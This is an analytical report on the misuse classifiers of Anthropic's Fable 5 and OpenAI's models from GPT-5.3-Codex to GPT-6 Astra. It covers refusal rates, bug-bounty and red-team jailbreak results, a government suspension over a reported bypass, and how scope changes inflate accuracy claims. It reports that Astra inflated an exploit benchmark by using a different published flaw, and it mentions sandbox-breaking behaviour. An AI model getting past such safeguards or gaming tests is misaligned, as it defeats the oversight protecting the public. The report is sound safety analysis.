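| System | Model guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
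| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic described the last system as an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that comparison starts from the shaky 2025 figure. Measured from the older system in the table, the drop is about 32%. The last system also refuses slightly more than the two before it, and it is uncertain whether it is safer than they are. At the rate for the earlier two-stage system, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The evidence that the last system is safer than the oldest design is stronger, though still thin. Readers can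 make these comparisons only because Cunningham and colleagues published attacks and refusals side by side.

All four systems refused fewer than one request in a thousand, but they could still have refused biologists often. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran its new classifiers on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialist questions that leaves out some clearly hazardous material. The classifiers blocked 72.3% of the questions. Few people ask Claude about laboratory virology, so a filter can block most requests in that field while blocking only a tiny share of all requests.

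### A different attacker

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of weapons questions was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it was worried about well-resourced attackers using them for very dangerous research.

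As with Opus 4, Anthropic acted without concluding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Its framework by then had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic treated the new model as having reached CB-1 and kept the older, narrower classifiers in place to address that risk. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

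A narrow filter is little use against such attackers. A well-funded team has its own biologists, who can check an answer and fill in what is missing. The team gains most from a model that speeds up the hard parts of its research, and its questions may look just like a vaccine developer's. To slow the team down, the filter has to cover a good deal of professional biology. By August Anthropic was citing the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

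A threat model should assume that the filter gives much less protection against a state programme than against a lone amateur. In June, Anthropic assessed that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unfiltered model, for example by stealing its weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter. Anthropic did not think that states were prioritising such attempts, and theft is slow and risky compared with opening an account. The filter still removes that easier route, and it may also stop well-funded groups that couldn't manage the theft.

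Anthropic also started with a broad filter because it had not finished building a precise classifier, and waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all of biology let people outside biology use Fable 5 in the meantime. The filter's breadth in June therefore partly reflects the launch schedule and is not purely a measure of danger.

### The viral-shell test

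Anthropic supported its claim about scientific ability by citing a test built on adeno-associated viruses. These viruses don't cause disease, and gene therapies use their outer shells to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell, each with a short added sequence. The model had to estimate the probability that each variant would still assemble properly. It couldn't have learned the results in training because they were unpublished.

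Each model had 24 hours, one high-end processor and no internet access, and could submit its predictions only once. In the simplest version of the test, the model relied on its own knowledge. In another, it could use ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. In three more, it could train its own protein model on public data, some of which came from another type of the virus and could be misleading. Anthropic ran each version eight times per model.

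Scores were given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working shell gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Anthropic would consider the result notable if a model using only its own knowledge beat a simple application of ESM-2.

Mythos 5, the configuration of the new model without the biology filter, passed and had the highest median score in every version. But every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards also beat ESM-2, including Opus 4.8, the model to which Anthropic was sending the blocked biology requests. In the launch announcement, Anthropic gives the win over specialised protein models as a reason for the broad filter, yet the fallback model had the same ability on this measure.

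Mythos 5 did stand out in how it handled the misleading data. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse with that data than without it, or worse than ESM-2, while Mythos 5's performance held steady. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement, which is plausible, but the test is modest. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict, there was no human score for comparison, and Anthropic itself regards the skill as necessary but insufficient for designing more complex viral features.

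A planning exercise gave Anthropic stronger evidence. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. All six used Mythos 5, and two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The generalists' results bear directly on CB-2 because they suggest the model can make up for missing expertise. But six teams is a very small sample, and one or two unusually good generalists could have produced the same result.

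Other findings kept Anthropic from declaring the threshold crossed. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that expert reviewers considered new. It also went ahead with plans after spotting flaws in them, and it missed how errors build up over a long project.

### What the broad filter caught

At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions in a test by someone who publishes as seconds0. It blocked all the high-school biology questions and 73% of the virology ones, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test had few questions per subject, so the difference between high-school biology and virology may mean little, but the overall pattern is consistent with a filter that responds more to a question's subject than to its danger. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 also refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity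 questions in tests by the testing company Vals AI.

Anthropic reported at launch that its filters, for all subjects together, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This sounds much milder but is compatible with the earlier figure, since most people use Claude for something other than biology. Even so, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the over-blocking as a running joke and mentions harmless requests that stopped users' sessions mid-task.

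### The August rewrite

Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 in June for reasons related to its cybersecurity filters. It revised the biology classifier on 7 August. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then retrained and checked the classifier in the usual way.

After the update, Fable 5 answered far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school or university biology, and gave health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked and went to Claude Opus 5 instead, so in practice Fable 5 still couldn't be used for professional biology research or drug development.

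This division makes sense given the attacker Anthropic now had in mind, a state weapons programme, which gains almost nothing from help with a blood test or a biology exam but could gain a great deal from molecular design. Anthropic had not become less worried about the model. In its August announcement, it said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and it described no new evidence of lower risk. The filter was still far broader than the one on Opus 4.

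The 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a more accurate classifier or a looser one, but it gives a rough upper limit on how often the new filter is triggered. If biology accounted for all of the 5% of sessions that triggered a filter at launch, and that share also fell by 85%, then 0.75% of sessions would still include a biology fallback. The true figure is presumably lower, because the cybersecurity filters accounted for some of the original 5%.

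The announcement gives no rate for missed harmful requests. Anthropic was more forthcoming in May 2025, when it published these block rates for the classifiers it was about to put on Opus 4:

| Test material | Prompts or answers blocked |
|---|---|
| Material from an internal trial of planning an attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks (10,000 examples) | 99.7% |
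| Attacks that had drawn detailed answers in an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a set of proxy questions about weapons-related knowledge | 64.6% |

The bug-bounty row is the most useful because Anthropic also ran its previous system on those attacks and reported that it blocked 93.1%. The share of attacks that got through fell from 6.9% with the old system to 1.7% with the new one. The same comparison between the June and August classifiers on Fable 5 would show whether the rewrite made an attacker's job easier.

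There is a case for keeping some of this private, because attackers could use a detailed breakdown of misses by subject to decide where to try first. Overall rates for a fixed set of attacks reveal much less, and Anthropic evidently thought them safe to publish in 2025.

The August boundary seems to have stayed in place for the September models. Anthropic kept the expanded safeguards on dual-use research biology, according to the system card as quoted by IntuitionLabs, a company that works on AI for the life sciences.

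### Access for vetted biologists

The remaining filter hurts professional biologists most, and Anthropic addresses this through trusted access. An early version came with Opus 4 in 2025, when Anthropic exempted some organisations from parts of the filter after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It continued to monitor them and could switch the filter back on.

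With Fable 5, Anthropic planned to do this on a larger scale. In June it proposed giving a small number of life-science researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. On 27 August Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was developing with the US government. In September, IntuitionLabs described the scheme, now called the Life Sciences Verification Program, as invite-only. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

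The terms also look somewhat tighter than the June plan. Anthropic says members can use versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards, so some filtering remains. The inclusion of Opus and Sonnet suggests that their filters hinder professionals too.

Every exemption gives an attacker another way around the filters. In 2025, Anthropic considered that an attacker might pose as a trusted customer or steal a trusted customer's access key, but judged this unlikely because of its vetting, security requirements and monitoring. That judgment is reasonable for amateurs but less reassuring for a state, which can run a real laboratory with real publications and a clean record, and could pass checks designed to catch impostors. The US government's involvement may help, since intelligence agencies could know things about a laboratory that a company's checks would miss.

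## Anthropic's cybersecurity filters on Fable 5

Anthropic chose when to revise Fable 5's biology filter, but it first changed the cybersecurity filter in response to government action. Three days after launch, the US government forced the model offline over a reported bypass. Anthropic brought it back with a stricter filter that also interrupted more ordinary programming. It then reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with each of the next two releases, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

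| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier |
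| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, which can search source code for vulnerabilities |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 |

### The filter at launch

In April, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this strength, only to cyber defenders and critical software providers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at agentic hacking, in which a model carries out several stages of an attack itself, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic therefore built Fable 5's classifiers to cover offensive work in general as well as exploits. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

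Anthropic also gave Fable 5 its largest safety margin so far, yet fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the filters. That share includes blocks on attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. It also includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so mistaken blocks must have affected a smaller share of sessions.

### Four categories of use

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block.

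| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in testing, writing exploits, attacks on passwords, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
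| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, reading security logs | Allow |

The safety margin depends on how sure the classifier must be that a request is safe, so it doesn't match the categories, which are based on what a request is for. It covers much of low-risk dual use, which Anthropic doesn't consider very worrying, and some benign use. For example, a programmer might ask why a program crashes when it writes outside its allotted memory. This is ordinary debugging, but many exploits start from the same kind of crash, so a classifier with a wide margin may block the request.

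Vulnerability finding counts as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and high-risk if they couldn't. A search can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when another developer releases a better model, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until someone has found it. A filter that reliably stops expert-level searches will probably have to stop many easy ones too.

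These rules block some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but blocks these techniques because they do so much harm in real attacks. In July, its list of benign work included taking malware apart to see how it works. By October, it was warning ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advising professionals to apply for the Cyber Verification Program. Either Anthropic had reclassified this work or the margin covered it.

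### Tests before launch

Anthropic ran its hacking evaluations with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The model made no progress on any of the tasks. Nobody tried to evade the filter, so the evaluations measured how much it covered, not how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

An outside partner tested Fable 5's safeguards by sending single-turn requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, and its safeguards were the most robust of any model the partner tested, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

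Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Participants spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but there could still be some that take a few hundred hours to find. If people found them at random, at an average rate of one per 333 hours, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A criminal group could easily have one person work on this full time for two months, which is about 333 hours.

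Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing period. This is probably the most important result for a threat model, since it suggests a skilled team with more time might have succeeded. Other outside teams attacked the safeguards on long hacking tasks and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic never expected to rule one out, but aimed to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that it could detect the attack before anyone used it widely.

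In another test, Anthropic had an AI attacker try to get each model to complete a short hacking task. The attacker had 400 turns and could restart or go back to an earlier point whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but one of those models, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Most tasks were also much simpler than real attacks. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic tasks, which seems to imply that some attempts on the simpler tasks succeeded.

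Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported mixed feelings among security experts, some of whom warned that the safeguards might not be enough.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic traces the government's order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. The researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

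The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* is the source for this account of the government's reasons, and Anthropic had an interest in making those reasons look weak. According to the statement, the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a possible jailbreak. It said they had given only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which it described as narrow.

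Anthropic complied but objected. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases by leading developers. That argument is convincing if, as Anthropic says, every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. The demonstration's modest results are a weaker defence, because officials may have been worried about what else the technique could do.

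People outside the company were also concerned. Four days after the order, Stokel-Walker (2026) described a dilemma in the Scientific American article *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, which is that the same tools can help both attackers and defenders. The order affected defenders directly, since Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 and had to wait two weeks for the government to approve its return to even some US organisations. They presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

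### Why tighten the filter?

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

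Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities. The new filter therefore barely hinders attackers looking for those vulnerabilities, while ordinary programmers lose access to the better model more often.

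One explanation is that Anthropic needed to satisfy the government. It developed the classifier in close cooperation with officials and announced it on the day they lifted the controls. Anthropic does not describe the classifier as a condition for lifting the controls, but the timing makes some connection likely.

There is also a security argument for the change. The comparison with weaker models shows that the reported results gave an attacker little, but the same technique might have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 is better than other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but doesn't report whether anyone tried to extend it. The exploit demonstration also doesn't fit well in the margin, because Anthropic lists writing exploits under high-risk dual use. It was therefore reasonable to block the technique before someone found a more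 harmful use for it, even if the original findings were minor.

The 99% figure is for a technique that Anthropic specifically trained the classifier to stop, so a variation might get through more often. An attacker can also keep trying. If 1% of attempts succeed and each is independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic responds that the few successes may reveal some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

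The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is second-hand and includes no figures. If it is accurate, government testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as grounds for taking the model offline, so the endorsement is poor evidence that Fable 5 needed a stricter filter.

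*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that many users decided in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Within a day, an outside testing company showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### What Fable 5.1 allowed

By September, Anthropic was losing goodwill because of the filters. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new safeguards, along with changes to price and data retention, as a response to customer feedback.

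The main change in scope let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic had tried to separate flaws other models could find from flaws they couldn't. In September, it separated source code from compiled binaries, which is much easier for a classifier.

Anthropic's test results help justify the change. The table compares two earlier models with Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with its safeguards off. The first two rows come from a test on about 830 targets in open-source software, and the third from a test on the Firefox browser.

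| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a vulnerability | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Trials in which it took full control of the program | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 trials | 245 | 221 | 131 |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as the Mythos models, and Anthropic already let all its users search source code for vulnerabilities with it. Allowing this on Fable 5.1 therefore gave attackers little they didn't already have. The Mythos models were much better than Opus 5 at writing exploits, and Anthropic continued to block that on Fable. However, the comparison only measures how often each model found flaws, not how subtle they were.

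### How a narrower scope can look like better accuracy

Anthropic described the drop of around 60% in cybersecurity interventions as a fall in false positives. An invented example shows how a change in scope can produce such a figure without any improvement in the filter's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose users send 1,000 requests related to cybersecurity:

| Type of request | Number sent | Blocked by old filter | Blocked by new filter |
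|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive coding | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Searching source code for vulnerabilities | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Writing exploits | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 429 | 189 |

The developer has decided to allow vulnerability searches. Total blocks fall by 56%, but the new filter blocks as many defensive coding requests and misses as many exploit requests as the old one.

If the developer judges both filters by the new rules, the old filter's 270 blocks on vulnerability searches count as mistakes, so false positives fall from 330 to 90, or by 73%. If it judges each filter by the rules in force at the time, those blocks were correct, so false positives rise from 60 to 90.

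Misses can disappear from the count in the same way. Suppose attackers sent 10 of the 300 vulnerability searches, and the filters blocked them at the same rate as everyone else's. The old filter would let 1 through and the new filter 9. Those 9 would not count as misses, because the new rules permit the searches, so the recorded miss rate would not rise even though attackers were getting more help.

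The Fable 5.1 system card compares false positives with those of Fable 5 at launch, before Anthropic tightened the filter in July. But the 60% figure compares Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which by September presumably meant the stricter July filter. Part of the 60% may therefore come from reversing the July change.

The classifier itself also seems to have improved. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Permission to search for vulnerabilities should explain little of this drop, because the sample was meant to contain work that Anthropic had never intended to block, such as fixing known flaws and responding to attacks.

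Other tests make it less likely that a looser filter produced that result. When Anthropic reran its 400-turn automated attack with an updated set of tasks, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking the new safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although it obtained exploits in four sessions with help from a weaker model. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon.

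Scope also affects what counts as a successful attack. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 24 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities. Gray Swan's automated attacker got the model to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but not to produce a working exploit. Anthropic did not treat this as a failure, because its policy now permits both identifying vulnerabilities and writing such inputs. In June, the government had taken Fable 5 offline after a report of broadly similar behaviour.

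The remaining restrictions still reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, the gap comes from cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

### What changed with Fable 5.2

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's chat, coding and office-work products. This figure covers all blocks, not just false positives. If this reduction and the September one applied to the same users and kind of work, users would now meet 16% of the blocks they met before Fable 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4). That is only a rough guide, because the September figure was for Claude Code users.

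The filter still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That makes a large change in scope less likely than in September and suggests that Anthropic either improved the classifier or reduced its safety margin. The company says the safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, which would favour an improved classifier, but it is hard to be confident without miss rates for both versions.

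Better monitoring could also have made a less cautious filter acceptable. Since June, Anthropic has used self-assessment, in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation immediately after it responds. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on Fable 5 in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the highest-priority ones. They also report that it has revealed serious, large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other safeguards had missed, but they do not specify whether this misuse involved hacking.

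Self-assessment wrongly flags about 1% of harmless conversations. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, it would flag about 78 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones. These flags are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically. The monitoring also happens after the model has answered, so it can help Anthropic stop a long campaign but cannot take back a vulnerability already revealed.

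This matters more as the model gets better at finding flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of Firefox. Pogorelec reports that a security company found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. In July, Anthropic classed the search for such flaws as high-risk and aimed to block it. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. If its users can still search source code freely, some may now be able to find vulnerabilities that the July rules were meant to stop them from finding.

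## OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic loosened its public cybersecurity filters in September and November 2026. OpenAI tightened its own from February to September of that year, reserving more and more hacking help for users it had vetted. Its models' capability ratings rose over the same period.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity capability. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

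| System card published (2026) | Model | Cyber rating | Main change for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | Frequent users of high-risk help must verify their identity |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | High | The same approach covers a general-purpose model |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | High | Large-scale vulnerability research and exploit chaining need vetted access |
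| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Safeguards block about ten times more activity |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Refusals are harder to jailbreak, and risky accounts get stricter ones |

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High

GPT-5.3-Codex is a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model qualified for a High rating, but could not rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

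OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications that have real vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The models did equally well on a set of professional hacking puzzles. The clearest difference was in practice attacks on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex in 8.

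However, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any of its long, multi-stage attack scenarios. The precaution looks reasonable in hindsight, because GPT-5.4 solved five of 11 such scenarios a month later.

### The first set of safeguards

OpenAI sorted cybersecurity requests into three main groups: low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use, and harmful actions. High-risk dual use includes complex exploits and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing passwords or running malware on someone else's system. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful actions and to help with most other work, using safe completions for high-risk requests.

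A fast classifier then picked out traffic related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decided which group it belonged to. OpenAI used the results to track each account's behaviour over time, and passed some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5.

OpenAI published error rates for the reasoning model on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. The model caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in the high-risk or harmful groups. OpenAI said it had accepted these mistaken flags to catch more dangerous activity. The share of mistaken flags could be quite different on ordinary traffic.

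Attackers could still get past the safeguards. In one campaign, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones, an average of one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute built one in about 10 hours. That jailbreak worked on 77.8% of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's test set when the attacker could try each request up to 200 times. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it could still ban the account of someone who got past the reasoning model. Account bans make sense against a long hacking campaign, which leaves time to notice a pattern, but they do less to stop an attacker who needs one exploit.

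### Tighter limits from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, so the restrictions no longer applied only to a specialist programming tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* reports that OpenAI also began blocking higher-risk requests from services with zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store customers' content. OpenAI presumably blocked these requests immediately because it had no stored conversations to review later.

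GPT-5.5 brought the first big change in scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the public could no longer get help with large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents or with exploit chaining, which means combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI now reserved this help for vetted users.

GPT-5.5 had improved at this sort of work. It passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 network scenarios, up from 11 for GPT-5.4, and kept up research on real software for days at a time. It still could not turn the flaws it found in well-defended software into a complete attack. OpenAI therefore kept the rating at High, but it also narrowed what the public could do with the model, a change the rating did not reflect.

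A group of outside cybersecurity advisers had warned OpenAI about blocking too much. They thought much vulnerability research should stay open to everyone if it involved open-source software, a test environment or the user's own systems, and produced only defensive results such as patches. But a user can easily claim to own a system, and a monitor reading the conversation often can't check that claim, though it can more easily detect the scale of a search.

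After six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden material for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI's contractors confirmed that the final version blocked the serious jailbreaks they had found. This is weaker evidence, because a patch for known attacks may not stop a new one.

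In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, blocked roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this would hinder harmless users, and let them retry a blocked request on a weaker model. The tenfold figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's 60% reductions, because either a wider scope or a more cautious threshold would raise it. The blocked activity also includes an unknown amount of harmless work.

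OpenAI also added a new kind of safeguard, activation classifiers, which resemble Anthropic's probes and run while the model writes. When a classifier detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm from the classifier may therefore cause only a short delay. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

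GPT-5.6 Sol was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol still lacked the judgement to choose promising flaws and turn them into working attacks on hardened software, so it stayed below the Critical level.

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview, which it planned to use to continue testing and coordinate with partners before a broader release. That explanation is compatible with a government request to limit access, but it is not evidence of one.

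### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Two months later, Astra built working attacks on a browser and an operating-system kernel, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of both, along with ordinary research tools, and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. The browser attack took Astra 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

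Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but OpenAI thinks the score is inflated. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5% on it, while GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, scored 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

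Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert assessments describe successful attacks on two. Applying the threshold to Astra therefore takes some judgement, and Irregular's results are a reason for doubt. The rating still seems sensible, because an attacker needs only one way into a widely used browser, and rating Astra too high would mainly add friction for users.

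### The Hugging Face incident

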